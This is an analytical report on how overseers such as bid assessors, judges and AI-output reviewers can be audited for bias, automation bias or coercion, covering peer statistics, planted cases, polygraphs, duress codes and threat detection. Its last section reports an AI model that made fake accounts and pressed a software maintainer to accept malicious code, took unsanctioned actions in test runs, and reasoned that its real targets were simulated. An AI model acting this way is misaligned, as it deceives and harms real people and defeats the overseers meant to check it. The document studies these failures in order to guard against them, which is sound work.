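If four experts give a bid 78 and the fifth gives it 95, the gap is 17. Wang says that systems already in use can flag this. But if the company has bought all five experts, they may all give it 95, and the gap is zero. The software then needs a standard from outside the committee:

excess = the committee's average mark − the mark that such credentials usually earn

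If a bid gets 95 and similar bids usually get 80, the excess is 15. The Jiangshan warning seems to have come from this kind of test, since the winner's marks were out of line with its credentials. But the usual mark comes from past tenders, and bribed committees may have marked some of those too, which would make the test less reliable.

How suspicious an excess of 15 points is depends on how much honest marks vary. If they follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points, about one honest bid in 740 will have an excess that large. In a tender with 26 honest bids, the chance that at least one will is about 3.5%. A bid with such an excess is also more likely to win, so some honest winners will look just like Feng's client.

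A cautious expert might add only 3 points. If honest gaps have a standard deviation of 6, nobody could notice this in one tender. But the standard deviation of the average gap over n tenders is 6/√n. After 36 tenders it is 1 point, so a steady favour of 3 points stands out. An expert who takes only one bribe in a career leaves no such pattern.

Bidding records show that an official favoured a company, and financial records like those in Zero Trust may show the bribe he received for it. Bribes are getting harder to find. Wang told Phoenix that some companies now pay three to five years after winning a bid, or give shares to an official's relatives. Wu Yunyuan, who chaired a state investment company in Liuzhou, had businessmen hold his bribes until he retired. His bank balance would not have shown them while he was in office, but the contracts he steered were on record from the start.

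An expert can also have good reason to give a bid an unusual mark. *AI评标，如何守住裁量边界* (Ji 吉, 2026) describes an AI system that helps experts assess bids for water projects in Zhejiang. Zeng Zhen, chief engineer at a provincial design institute, warns that the system may undervalue an innovative design because its data contains nothing similar. An expert who recognised the design's merit would then appear to be favouring the company that submitted it.

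In one pilot, the experts' assessments deviated from the AI's by an average of 5.1%, at least three-quarters less than before they had its help. The water authority presents this as evidence of a common standard. But the experts receive the AI's assessment as a reference, and large deviations can affect their professional credit records, so they have a reason to agree with it even when it is wrong. The smaller deviation could therefore reflect better judgement or automation bias. Wang describes a better arrangement in some other places, where the AI and the experts score separately and officials investigate any differences.

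If the AI's assessment becomes the standard, people have a reason to corrupt it. To reduce this risk, Zhejiang had more than 30 experts label the training material in pairs, without seeing each other's work, and a third expert checked any disagreement. Each expert saw only a random part of the criteria, which makes it harder for one of them to bias the whole system. Bidders can still study which bids the AI rates highly and use AI to write similar ones.

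### What the published figures leave out

Hubei province put a similar system into trial use in November 2025. 中国新闻周刊's *整治招投标领域腐败，中央纪委出手了* (2026), a report in the magazine China News Weekly, says that it has screened 66,935 projects and issued 121,913 warnings, or 1.8 for every project. The authorities were still checking them in December 2026. Corruption may be common in Hubei's tenders, but running many tests at once can also produce a lot of warnings. If a system applies m independent tests, and each one wrongly flags a share α of clean projects, the chance that a clean project gets at least one warning is

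1 − (1 − α)ᵐ

China's customs service uses 65 models to screen its tenders. If each model wrongly flagged 1% of clean projects, and their errors were independent, 48% of clean projects would get at least one warning. Real tests overlap, which would lower this figure, but nobody has published the models' actual false-positive rate.

The Hefei figures are more informative. According to Xinhua, human experts reviewed 657 of the AI's cases and unanimously accepted its findings in 91.17% of them, or all but 58. Local officials also say that the alerts helped to solve 324 cases of collusion, but they don't say how many alerts turned up no collusion or how many rigged tenders the model missed. In *广州招投标系统有了“智慧大脑”*, Chen Zeyun (陈泽云, 2026) reports 95% accuracy for a Guangzhou program that checks tender documents for unfair conditions. If 5% of documents contained such conditions, a program that approved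 everything would also be 95% accurate.

In *The Sword That Cuts Inward*, a favourable commentary, Xiong states that Zhejiang's systems issued 198,000 red alerts and that 73% proved correct, which would leave about 53,000 that did not. Xiong gives no source for these figures and also says the Zhejiang system covered 30 counties and cities, apparently confusing it with Zero Trust.

The evidence that oversight prevents corruption, not just detects it, comes from an older reform. One of Wang's students studied the Yangtze River Delta and found that putting public trading under unified supervision cut the number of officials who committed job-related crimes by about four per 10,000 a year. This finding supports central records and common rules, which AI systems need, but it doesn't measure what AI adds.

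### Who controls the observer

Officials defend these systems mainly by arguing that they can check more than staff can. Wang Rongfei, who works for Jiangshan's anti-graft agency, told CCTV that his team could not look at every project. Before electronic bidding, staff could spend a week finding the papers for one tender, and they relied largely on complaints to decide where to look. Supporters also hope to stop corruption early. Zhang Yi said that Zero Trust was meant to "save" officials before they went further.

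Xiong argues that such software restrains people with power and does not monitor ordinary citizens. This fairly describes its main targets, although Zero Trust also searched the affairs of officials' relatives and friends. These systems can help convict powerful people. Yang (2026), in *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft*, reports that investigators used data analysis in the case of Li Yong, the former general manager of a national oil company, who was sentenced to 14 years for bribery. This shows that software helped build the case against him, but not that it selected him as a target.

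The hardest people to catch are the heads of local governments and state bodies, who have the final say over projects. A business owner told China News Weekly that some leaders make deals with bidders before the formal tender begins. Software that examines bids and the scores they receive will miss these deals unless they leave a trace in the documents. Zhang Zhen, a law professor in Chongqing, suggests requiring a written record whenever a leader intervenes in a tender. This would help if leaders or their staff dared to record the intervention.

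The discipline commission can examine anyone whose records it can obtain, but it also decides whose records to examine and which warnings to pursue. Cowhig similarly argues that the results depend on who controls the data and defines what counts as abnormal. With more than 120,000 warnings in one province, investigators must choose among them. A leader could have investigators pursue rivals and leave allies alone, and every resulting conviction might still rest on sound evidence. In a 2025 commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Stefanie Kam warns that tying AI to the party's political norms could centralise power. She notes that several senior officials were accused of disloyalty as well as corruption. Forethought wanted safeguards at AI companies that would work even against senior executives. The Chinese arrangement has no obvious equivalent, because the people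 at the top control the body that receives the alerts.

Accused officials also need a way to challenge a warning. A researcher on Zero Trust admitted to Chen that the system was "not very good at explaining" how it reached its conclusions. Wang now insists that a warning is a lead, not evidence, and must come with its basis, such as an odd price or a shared shareholder. Some warnings already meet this standard. In Wugang, Hunan, software flagged work on a single road that had been split into contracts of about 3.25 million and 2.77 million yuan, each below the 4 million yuan threshold for compulsory open tendering. Anyone can check those figures, and an official with a good reason for the split could explain it.

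At a trial, the evidence that investigators gather later should matter more than the system's original flag. But most people Zero Trust caught received only a warning or a minor punishment. A weak flag could do more harm in those cases because a court may never examine it. Zhejiang's water authority says it is still improving its procedure for objections to bid assessments, which would help bidders but would not give an accused official the right to see the data behind a flag. Yang Weidong, a law professor in Beijing, told China Daily that preventing the abuse of information is as critical as fighting corruption, and called for strict compliance with the country's privacy law. The systems may already be hindering honest officials. Wang has noticed that some now hesitate to hold even normal meetings with companies.

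A planned change to the bidding law would also let people outside the commission check the committees. Xinhua's *China mulls law revision to improve bidding oversight, curb corruption* (2026) reports that the draft would require public bodies to disclose how they chose a winner and their main reasons. A losing company could then compare those reasons with its own bid.

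## Measuring bias in judges and other reviewers

The New York researchers could check their models against retired judges' verdicts, but most overseers' decisions have no known correct answer to check against. Nobody can look up whether an asylum seeker would have faced persecution at home, or whether a model that a reviewer blocked would have done harm. An auditor can still look for bias by comparing people who decide similar cases, by changing an irrelevant detail to see whether the decision changes, or by secretly including cases whose correct answers are known.

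### Comparing reviewers who get similar cases

If a court assigns cases at random, every judge receives about the same mix of strong and weak cases in the long run, so a large and lasting difference between two judges' decisions must come from the judges.

In 2016 Michaël Benesty, a lawyer and machine learning expert, made this comparison for French asylum cases. Some judges rejected almost every request and others rejected very few, according to Verfassungsblog's *France Criminalises Research on Judges* (2019). In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), the law professors Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag found that Colombian applicants in Miami's immigration court had a 5% chance of winning asylum before one judge and an 88% chance before another in the same building.

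If both judges saw the same mix of cases and the right grant rate was r percent, the first judge, who granted 5%, must have got at least |r − 5| percent of them wrong, and the second, who granted 88%, at least |88 − r| percent. We don't know r, but whatever it is, the two error rates add up to at least 83%. The grant rates don't show which judge made most of the mistakes.

Smaller gaps could be luck. Suppose that 20 reviewers each decide 200 randomly assigned cases, and that they override the AI system in 10% of cases on average. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a reviewer's observed rate and their true rate, is

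√[p(1 − p)/n] = √(0.10 × 0.90/200) ≈ 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points

With the usual 5% significance threshold, an auditor flags anyone more than 1.96 standard errors from the average, which here means an override rate below 5.8% or above 14.2%. If all 20 reviewers are equally fair, each has about a 5% chance of being flagged. The auditor should therefore expect to flag one fair reviewer, and the chance of flagging at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. An auditor who repeats the test every quarter with new cases will flag about four fair reviewers a year.

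To keep the chance of any false alarm in the group near 5%, the auditor can divide the significance threshold by 20 and flag only people more than about 6.4 points from the average. This stricter test misses more real problems. If a reviewer has become too trusting and their true override rate is 5%, half what it should be, the looser test would catch them about 70% of the time and the stricter one only about 20%. With 800 cases per reviewer, the stricter test would catch nearly all such reviewers. A hospital or an immigration court may have that many cases, but an AI company with a few model releases a year does not.

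An overall rate can also hide bias between groups. A reviewer who overrides 15% of decisions in favour of one ethnic group and 5% of those in favour of another can have an overall rate of 10%, the same as the average reviewer. The auditor has to compare the two groups within that reviewer's record. With 100 cases from each group, the standard error of the difference is about 4.2 points, so the 10-point gap would usually be statistically significant at the 5% level. The more groups and reviewers the auditor compares, the more gaps of this size will turn up by chance.

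Measuring bias by comparing reviewers' records depends on random assignment of cases. If a manager gives the hardest files to the most experienced reviewer, that person's unusual record may only reflect the difficulty of the files. Statistical adjustment for the type of case helps, but it can only account for recorded differences.

### Biases that all the reviewers share

Comparison with peers has a more basic limit. A reviewer's long-run override rate can be written as

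rate = m + b + d

where m is the rate that the merits call for, b is a bias that all the reviewers share and d is this reviewer's own departure from the group. When the auditor subtracts the group's average, m and b both disappear. The test measures only d, so it would give the same result whether the shared bias was zero or enormous.

Suppose an AI system is wrong in 15% of cases. Nineteen of the 20 reviewers have come to trust it and override only 10% of its decisions. The twentieth reads every file carefully, finds every error and overrides 15%. The group's average is then 10.25%. The careful reviewer is 4.75 points above it, which is enough for the 5% test to flag them, even though they are the only one doing the job properly.

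The New York police supervisors who approved every stop in their units, lawful or not, would likewise not have stood out when compared with one another. A flag from a peer comparison is therefore a good reason to read some of the reviewer's cases, but not enough to justify correcting the reviewer.

### Changing one detail and planting known answers

Matched cases can expose some shared biases. An auditor writes two versions of a file that differ only in a feature that should not matter, such as the applicant's name, and sends each version to a different half of the reviewers. The two halves should approve the applicant equally often, whether or not approval is the right decision.

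In *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences* (2006), the psychologists Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack had German legal professionals read about a shoplifting case and roll a pair of dice loaded to total either three or nine. Those who rolled a nine proposed a sentence of about eight months on average, and those who rolled a three proposed about five. The dice should not have affected the sentence, so the difference showed bias even without knowing what the correct sentence was. Comparing the participants with one another would not have revealed this bias if they had all rolled nines.

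Dividing the reviewers in half measures the group's bias but gives little information about any one reviewer. To test an individual, the auditor needs many different files with the irrelevant feature varied at random, because a reviewer who receives the same file twice under two names will probably notice. The method also cannot detect mistakes that affect both versions equally, such as when a judge refuses everyone regardless of name.

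Planted test cases can expose that judge because someone has established in advance that certain applicants should win. They can also expose the 19 trusting reviewers in the example above and give reviewers a reason to stay alert. But a good score on a modest number of planted cases doesn't rule out a substantial miss rate. If a reviewer catches all 20 planted errors, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, because someone who misses 14% of errors has about a 5% chance of catching 20 in a row (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

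The people who write the planted cases also have to get the answers right. They can plant only the kinds of error they know about, so the test will miss any blind spot they share with the reviewers. Keeping the test secret is much easier in some jobs than in others. A hospital can add an old scan with a confirmed diagnosis to a radiologist's queue, but a court can hardly hold a hearing for a fictional refugee. Judges would have to decide written cases that they knew were exercises, and they might take more care than usual.

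### Reviewers who come to believe the AI

Overseers usually see an AI system's answer before they judge it, so they probably share a bias towards trusting it too much. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested how well people check AI answers to questions outside their expertise. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes.

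The researchers first reanalysed an influential 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, which seemed to show that people could supervise a language model by questioning it. People chatting with the model had answered hard questions better than either the people or the model did alone. But in 399 attempts at factual questions, participants who reached the right answer had sent the model fewer messages (4.5 on average) than those who got it wrong (5.6), and participants did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

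The evidence for this is indirect, since hard questions probably cause both longer conversations and more mistakes. On a second task, about stories too long to read in the time allowed, the length of the conversation had no significant relationship with accuracy. But the suggested strategy could easily produce the original result. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40% of a set of two-choice questions and guesses the rest, for a score of 70%, while the model scores 75% on every kind of question. If the person defers whenever they don't know, the pair will score

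40% + (60% × 75%) = 85%

The person and the model do better together than either does alone, even though the person catches errors only on questions they could have answered alone. If every question were too hard for the person, the pair would do exactly as well as the model.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 192 people recruited online answered difficult two-choice questions after talking to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and the people using it were right 69% of the time. A group that also read short AI-written arguments for both answers scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score.

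In the main experiment, people had more time and better tools. The 106 participants, all freelancers in the United Kingdom, each answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, they estimated the probability of each answer, read the answer given by GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

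The guidance did not help. The group that received it got 73% of the questions right and the other group 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 got 75% right, so a participant who accepted all its answers without reading them would have done slightly better than the average participant with about 16 hours of research. For the items GPT-4 got wrong, specialists later judged that only 39% of its suggested questions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

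The participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even on the 12 questions where the answer was wrong, although the increase was smaller on those. Several explained that they had concluded the AI was correct because they found nothing to contradict it. But in a specialised field, a layperson may find nothing because they don't know what would count as a contradiction.

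It's less clear how much of this was confirmation bias. Nobody in the experiment researched the questions without first seeing GPT-4's answer, so online sources may have been misleading on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. The participants were laypeople, and Recchia and colleagues do not claim that stronger methods of oversight would fail similarly. A trained radiologist reading a scan should do better than a freelancer checking an answer about surgery.

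The participants' individual scores had a standard deviation of only 4 to 6 points, close to what luck alone would produce over 48 questions. An auditor who compared participants with one another would therefore have learned almost nothing about their misplaced confidence. The researchers found it because they knew the right answers, as an auditor would with planted test cases. A simple precaution would be to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's, though on questions they cannot answer unaided they would mostly be recording guesses.

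### The French ban on comparing judges

Benesty put his asylum results on a public website, where people could also use his software to look for bias in other kinds of decisions. French judges had not commented when he sent them the analysis in advance, but they reacted quickly to the website. Lower-court judges flooded him with emails, and the administrative judges' union published several critical articles.

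In March 2019 France became the first country to ban such research explicitly. Article 33 of its justice reform law forbids anyone to reuse the identity data of judges or court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their actual or supposed professional practices. The maximum penalty is five years in prison. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French legislation, upheld the ban the same month. French lawyers soon asked for similar protection, as Legal Futures' *French law banning naming of judges “will not stop analytics”* reported.

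The legal scholars Malcolm Langford and Mikael Rask Madsen, writing for Verfassungsblog, called the law a clear violation of freedom of expression. They accepted that judges need protection from harassment but argued that the ban goes much further than that. It covers academic research as well as commercial software, and on their reading might cover ordinary legal scholarship that links a doctrine to a particular judge. They also pointed out that American judges have been studied in this way since the 1940s. To them, the ban seemed designed mainly to prevent embarrassment over inconsistent rulings.

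Union syndicale des magistrats (2025), the largest union of French judges, argues that published comparisons of judges put pressure on them to change how they rule, and that the people who make them never examine whether the rulings followed the law. The second point is correct and applies to every peer comparison. The union adds that a presiding judge may appear lenient or severe because of decisions made by a panel whose members change at almost every hearing. A statistician can use those changes to estimate each member's influence, but the estimate needs many more cases because French courts do not publish dissenting opinions.

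The union's other main concern is judges' safety. It describes a judge whom another parent confronted at her son's school and practically ordered to justify an acquittal. The parent had learned the judge's name from the press, so a ban on statistical analysis would not have helped. Hiding judges' names in published decisions might protect some of them better, and the union wants the law to require it in every case.

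A working group under Daniel Ludet, an honorary judge of France's highest civil and criminal court, almost unanimously recommended removing the names of judges, clerks and lawyers from the decisions that courts publish online. By then the courts had published about 1.3 million decisions online and expected eventually to add nearly 2 million a year, according to the group's report, Ministère de la Justice's *Rapport sur l’évolution de l’open data des décisions de justice* (2025). Publishers, researchers and legal technology companies could have paid for a licence to use fuller versions that included the names. But the report's draft law kept the 2019 ban on using judges' names to compare them, with no exception for researchers or other licence holders.

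Article 10 of a 2026 French criminal justice bill would have hidden the names of judges and clerks to prevent people from profiling them with generative AI, according to an amendment in the Assemblée nationale. Members of parliament voted to delete the article. K/Bidi, Castor and colleagues (2026), in *Amendement n° 26*, argued that open court data serves the public interest, and Houlié (2026), in *Amendement n° 6*, objected that anonymity would make decisions harder to understand and weaken the analysis of case law. The compromise text in the Assemblée nationale's *2e séance du 8 juillet 2026* (2026) left the article out, and the bill became law without it on 23 July.

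The 2019 ban therefore remains in force in December 2026, and judges' names stay public unless a judge gets their name removed for safety or privacy reasons. Anyone may read a named judge's rulings one after another, but comparing them systematically with a colleague's is a crime. The union doubts that the ban achieves even its own aim, because people can still combine court data with social media and spread the results. If the union is right, the ban mainly deters universities and companies, which publish under their own names and are the most likely to do the statistics properly.

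The ban may not stop a court from auditing its own judges. It prohibits "reuse", which in French open-data law generally means use for a purpose other than the public task that produced the data. A court could argue that studying its own rulings to improve its work is part of that task. The judges' objections to an internal audit would also be weaker, since the court could show each judge their own figures in private and exclude cases decided by panels. But the public would depend on the courts to report their own bias.

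### Chinese sentencing warnings and the pressure to conform

Chinese courts use software that extracts the main facts from a case file, finds earlier cases with similar facts and works out the usual range of sentences. If the judge's draft sentence falls too far outside that range, the software issues a warning. Some courts also send the warning to the judge's superiors.

In July 2022 Stephen Chen, the journalist who had described Zero Trust, reported in the South China Morning Post that judges had to consult an AI system on every case and explain in writing any decision to reject its recommendation. That December, China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion under which AI output is only for reference and judges remain responsible for their decisions. It also encouraged courts to use warnings about rulings that deviate from the norm.

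There is a good case for such warnings. Two people who commit the same crime in the same circumstances should not receive very different sentences because they came before different judges. A defendant in Miami's immigration court would have had reason to want a system that flagged both the 5% judge and the 88% judge. A warning before the ruling can also prevent an injustice that Benesty's statistics could only describe afterwards. An unusually light sentence, like an unusually high mark for a bid, may be a sign of bribery.

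But the software compares judges with other judges, so it cannot detect a bias they share. Suppose that the right sentence for some offence is 24 months, and that judges give 30 months on average with a standard deviation of 6. A typical error, combining the shared bias with the spread between judges, is

√(6² + 6²) ≈ 8.5 months

If the warnings cut the spread in half, the typical error falls to √(6² + 3²), or about 6.7 months, which is a real improvement for defendants. But the average sentence is still 30 months, and very few judges still get it right. Assuming a normal distribution, the share of sentences that are 24 months or less falls from about 16% to about 2%. If the software then learns from the new sentences, the range it treats as normal will narrow, and it will start to issue warnings about smaller departures.

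French judges also complained that Benesty's figures would push them towards the average outcome. Published figures exert this pressure by embarrassing judges who depart from the average. In China, the pressure can come from a judge's own superiors, and judges who disagree with the software can face extra paperwork. A busy judge may follow the software's recommendation to avoid having to explain a different decision, even if the recommendation is officially only for reference. An overseer who must report every override may do the same.

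A court could ease this pressure by also asking judges to explain some randomly chosen ordinary sentences, so that being asked for an explanation would no longer mark a judge as deviant. It could also give a flagged case to a second judge who sees neither the first judge's sentence nor the software's range. If the second judge reaches a similar sentence, the usual range may need correcting.

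## Detecting that an overseer is being coerced

The comparisons that expose a biased judge do little to detect a threat that changes only one decision. Suppose a reviewer would have overridden the AI system in 20 of 200 cases, but somebody forces her to accept one of those 20 decisions. Her override rate falls from 10% to 9.5%, a change well within the standard error of 2.1 percentage points.

The victim also has a reason to hide the coercion. Someone who threatens a reviewer's family will usually demand silence, and the reviewer may protect her family by making the approval look as ordinary as possible. Nobody seems to have measured how often overseers are coerced. It is presumably very rare, which makes it hard for any detector to work well. The best-known illustration of this problem comes from the search for spies.

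### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions, and the examiner infers from changes in them whether the person is lying. The US Department of Energy used it to screen staff for spies. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) assessed this practice using a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 people, including 10 spies.

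The council assumed a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, which is better than the research supports. The index is the probability that a randomly chosen spy will look more deceptive than a randomly chosen loyal employee. The examiner still has to decide how suspicious a result must be to count as a failure.

| Threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Share of failures who are spies |
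|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | 0.5% |
| Set to avoid false alarms | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 | 4.9% |

Both rows describe the same test with different thresholds. In signal detection terms, d′ is about 1.8 in each, and the threshold c rises from near 0 to about 1.75. The stricter setting classifies 99.5% of employees correctly, which is lower than the 99.9% that passing everyone would achieve.

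The arithmetic is easiest to follow in odds:

odds after a failed test = odds before the test × (hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

Before the test, the odds that an employee is a spy are 1 to 999. At the looser setting, the hit rate is 80% and the false-alarm rate is 16%, so a failed test multiplies the odds by 5, to about 1 to 200. At the stricter setting, a failed test multiplies the odds by about 51, but an employee who fails is still probably loyal. A failed test would have to multiply the odds by 999 to make them even.

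Real polygraph screening is probably worse than this. The National Research Council relied on 57 studies and called the evidence overall "scanty and scientifically weak". Nearly all the studies tested people about a specific incident, such as a mock crime, whereas screeners ask vague questions about a whole career. Fear of being judged a liar produces much the same responses as lying, and truthful people may react more strongly if they belong to a stigmatised group or know that others think them guilty. A trained spy may also be able to control the responses. *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (Cumming, 2007) reports that the department stopped testing applicants and employees without specific cause in October 2006. Courts in Poland, Japan and the Czech Republic still accept polygraph results as evidence, according to *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against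 the polygraph*.

### Fear in the body

An observer AI could look for coercion by checking for signs of fear rather than signs of lying, because fear affects the body more directly. *Fighting Coercion Attacks in Key Generation using Skin Conductance* (Gupta and Gao, 2010) proposes computing a cryptographic key from the user's voice and skin conductance, which changes under stress. A user must be calm to produce the right key, so an attacker who knew how the system worked would have no reason to threaten the user.

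Researchers tested the idea on 39 people. In one experiment, participants watched a horror film while a fake heartbeat sped up. In another, the researchers warned each participant never to press the ALT key, then left the room. The computer was set to restart with error messages whether or not the participant had pressed the key. When a researcher came back and accused them of destroying the data, some participants apologised and some confessed.

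In the second experiment, the system missed 3.2% of the stressed readings and wrongly rejected 2.2% of the calm ones using skin conductance alone, at what seems to be one of the better software settings. When the researchers added voice, it missed 6% to 15% of the stressed readings at most settings and up to 22% at others.

An alarm from a sensor with a 96.8% hit rate and a 2.2% false-alarm rate multiplies the odds of coercion by 44, far more than the polygraph does. But if attackers force one sign-off in 10,000, the sensor will raise about 220 false alarms for each forced sign-off. This matters more when people make more decisions. A hospital whose radiologists sign 100,000 readings a year would get about 2,200 false alarms. An AI company with 25 reviewers who each sign four releases a year would get about two, and could follow up on both with a private conversation, even though nearly every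 alarm would be false.

The false-alarm rate would very likely be higher in real use. Gupta and Gao compared calm people with frightened ones, in a quiet room at a steady temperature, on a single occasion. They expect more wrongful rejections when users are angry, sad or happy. A reviewer about to release a powerful AI model may also be nervous without being coerced. Misses could increase too, since an attacker might sedate the victim, a possibility the researchers left for later work.

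A lock that shuts out overseers who seem afraid would also shut out one who is frightened because the AI system is doing something dangerous. This is another reason not to put such a lock on the stop button.

Software can estimate a person's pulse without touching them, from tiny colour changes in a video of the face. Zhu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *SVC 2026*, report that most such methods perform much worse when the lighting, the camera, the person's skin tone or their movement differs from the training data. An AI observer using these methods might raise more false alarms about some overseers because of their skin colour. European law bans most inference of emotions at work.

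### Asking the overseer and judging the answer

An observer could instead ask the overseer whether anyone is putting pressure on her, and analyse her face and voice as she replies. This would require a lie detector that works on new people and in new settings.

Zhu and colleagues organised a competition to test how well lie-detection systems work on material unlike their training data. The training recordings came from courtrooms, laboratories and a game on an American talk show. Eighteen teams took part. The winner classified 71% of the test recordings correctly, and the next two teams about 57%. Those two also scored very low on a measure of how well they found lies, which suggests that their systems labelled nearly everything truthful.

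Many higher figures come from easier tests. *Multimodal Behavioral Sensors for Lie Detection* (Grabowski, Łuczaj and Saeed, 2025) reports 74.4% for a video model on clips from a British comedy game show. In a comparison in *GenLie* (2026), an earlier network, FacialCueNet, classified 93% of a set of courtroom clips correctly. On two other datasets, it scored 52 or 53 at ranking liars above truth-tellers, where 50 is chance. The courtroom set has only 121 clips of 56 speakers, and its labels come from trial outcomes. The network may have learned something peculiar to those recordings.

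Even a good lie detector might fail on a coerced reviewer. The liars in these datasets are mostly playing a game or following instructions, while a coerced reviewer believes that a convincing lie will keep her family safe. Her fear might make her lies easier to detect, or it might make her prepare very carefully, and none of these datasets was designed to test which happens.

### Duress codes

The victim can provide much better evidence herself if the attacker won't notice her doing it. A duress code, or panic password, appears to work normally but secretly signals that someone is forcing the user to enter it. With some burglar alarms, for example, the owner's usual code might be 1234 and the duress code 1243. Either one switches off the siren, but the second also alerts the police.

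In *Panic Passwords* (2008), Clark and Hengartner worked out when duress codes succeed. They assumed that the attacker knows how the scheme works, can watch what the victim types and can make her log in more than once. He can also force her to write down every code she knows and then pick one at random. They assumed that he cannot corrupt the person or system that receives the signal.

Whether he can defeat a two-code scheme depends on what he wants. An intruder who needs to avoid the police gains nothing by making the victim enter both codes, because one of them will certainly raise the alarm. His best option is to choose between her codes at random, which works half the time. If she has k duress codes as well as the real one, his chance falls to

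1/(k + 1)

With nine duress codes it would be 10%.

A robber at a cash machine has a different aim. Suppose the duress code makes the machine issue marked banknotes. The robber expects to be gone before the police arrive, so he makes the victim withdraw money twice with different codes. One of the two withdrawals must then be genuine.

Someone who wants an AI model released is more like the robber, since he needs only one genuine approval. Clark and Hengartner's remedy is to lock the account whenever anyone enters two different valid codes within a set period. The duress code must not trigger the lock by itself, because the attacker would then know the victim had used it and could punish her. But if he knows she logged in normally within that period, he can infer from a lock that the code she has just entered is the duress code.

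A lock also does little against an attacker who can wait, such as an employer or a violent partner. For these cases, Clark and Hengartner suggest a password of five dictionary words. Any other five dictionary words signal duress, and anything else counts as a typing error. A dictionary of 25,000 words gives about 10²² combinations, so the attacker cannot exhaust the victim's supply of duress codes. The scheme also reduces false alarms, because most misspellings are not words, whereas an owner in a hurry could easily type 1243 for 1234. But an attacker who has often watched the victim log in may notice that the words have changed.

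If the overseer can reset a forgotten code online, an attacker can force her to reset it and then choose the new one himself. Clark and Hengartner therefore recommend setting codes in person, somewhere free of coercion. Whoever receives the alert must also be trustworthy, which rules out a security team that answers to the executive making the threat.

A bribed overseer doesn't want to reveal the bribe, but duress codes can still make some bribes less attractive. In an online election, a voter who sells her vote could enter a duress code that makes the server secretly discard the vote, and the buyer couldn't tell. This works only when the briber can't see the result, and someone who pays for the release of an AI model can check whether it is released.

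The main limit of duress passwords is that the victim has to decide to use them. In *The Password You Hope You Never Use*, a survey of 281 people, respondents thought duress passwords were well suited to critical institutions, because a successful attack there could do so much damage. But a reviewer whose child is in danger may reasonably conclude that obeying is safer than relying on a rescue she can't confirm is coming.

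### Reading messages for threats

Some threats are made in writing, and a language model could search an overseer's work messages for them. There seem to be no published error rates for this task. The most similar task with plenty of data is detecting lies in text.

Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, reviewed 25 years of research on the subject and combined results from 3,653 models. They estimated an average accuracy of 74.4% when half the statements are lies. Large language models did no better than much simpler statistical methods. Careful manual analysis reaches about 70%, so the researchers suspect that better software alone will not raise accuracy above a ceiling of 70% to 75%.

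Few of the studies resemble what an observer AI would face. Only about one in eight of the reports used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify, and researchers tested only about a quarter of the models on data independent of their training set. The models also performed badly when the classes were unequal. When 90% of the statements belonged to one class, average accuracy was 83.6%, worse than the 90% a program would get by always giving the more common answer. The imbalance would be far greater among an overseer's messages.

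Suppose a reviewer receives 12,000 messages in a year, and 12 of them contain threats. A detector that correctly classified 74.4% of each kind of message would find about nine of the threats and wrongly flag about 3,070 ordinary messages.

Explicit threats should be easier to detect than lies, because a threat only works if the recipient understands it, whereas a liar tries to make a false statement look true. Current language models are also much stronger than most of those in the reviewed studies, and would be unlikely to miss "approve this or you will regret it". Veiled threats are harder to detect. "I hope your daughter likes her new school" is kind from a friend but frightening from a stranger who wants a signature, so to recognise the threat, the observer would have to know who the sender is and what decision the reviewer is about to make.

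### When the pressure comes from an AI

In July 2026, an AI model pressured a real overseer during a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test of how well models could solve a cybersecurity challenge. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it (AISI, 2026, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*). The maintainer counts as an overseer here because maintainers decide which proposed changes go into a piece of software. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no real-world harm.

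The conditions were unusual because the institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off safeguards against misuse, but nobody had told Mythos 5 to deceive anyone. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Most of those 9 runs did not involve pressure on a maintainer.

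*Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the model as telling the maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair". A sincere contributor could have written the same sentence, so a search for threatening language might well have missed this attempt. The exchange was manipulative because the apparently separate people were one AI system trying to place malicious code. An observer protecting the maintainer would have had to check who was behind the accounts.

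According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute discovered the incident when its general security monitoring detected unusual network traffic, not by reading messages. Staff then looked at what the model had been doing. The institute has since begun to introduce monitoring of such tests as they run.

Another approach is to read the reasoning of the AI that applies the pressure, but *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives grounds for caution. In simulated repetitions of the test, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. An observer who searched its reasoning for an intention to harm someone could instead find a statement that nobody real was involved.

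### How much each kind of evidence is worth

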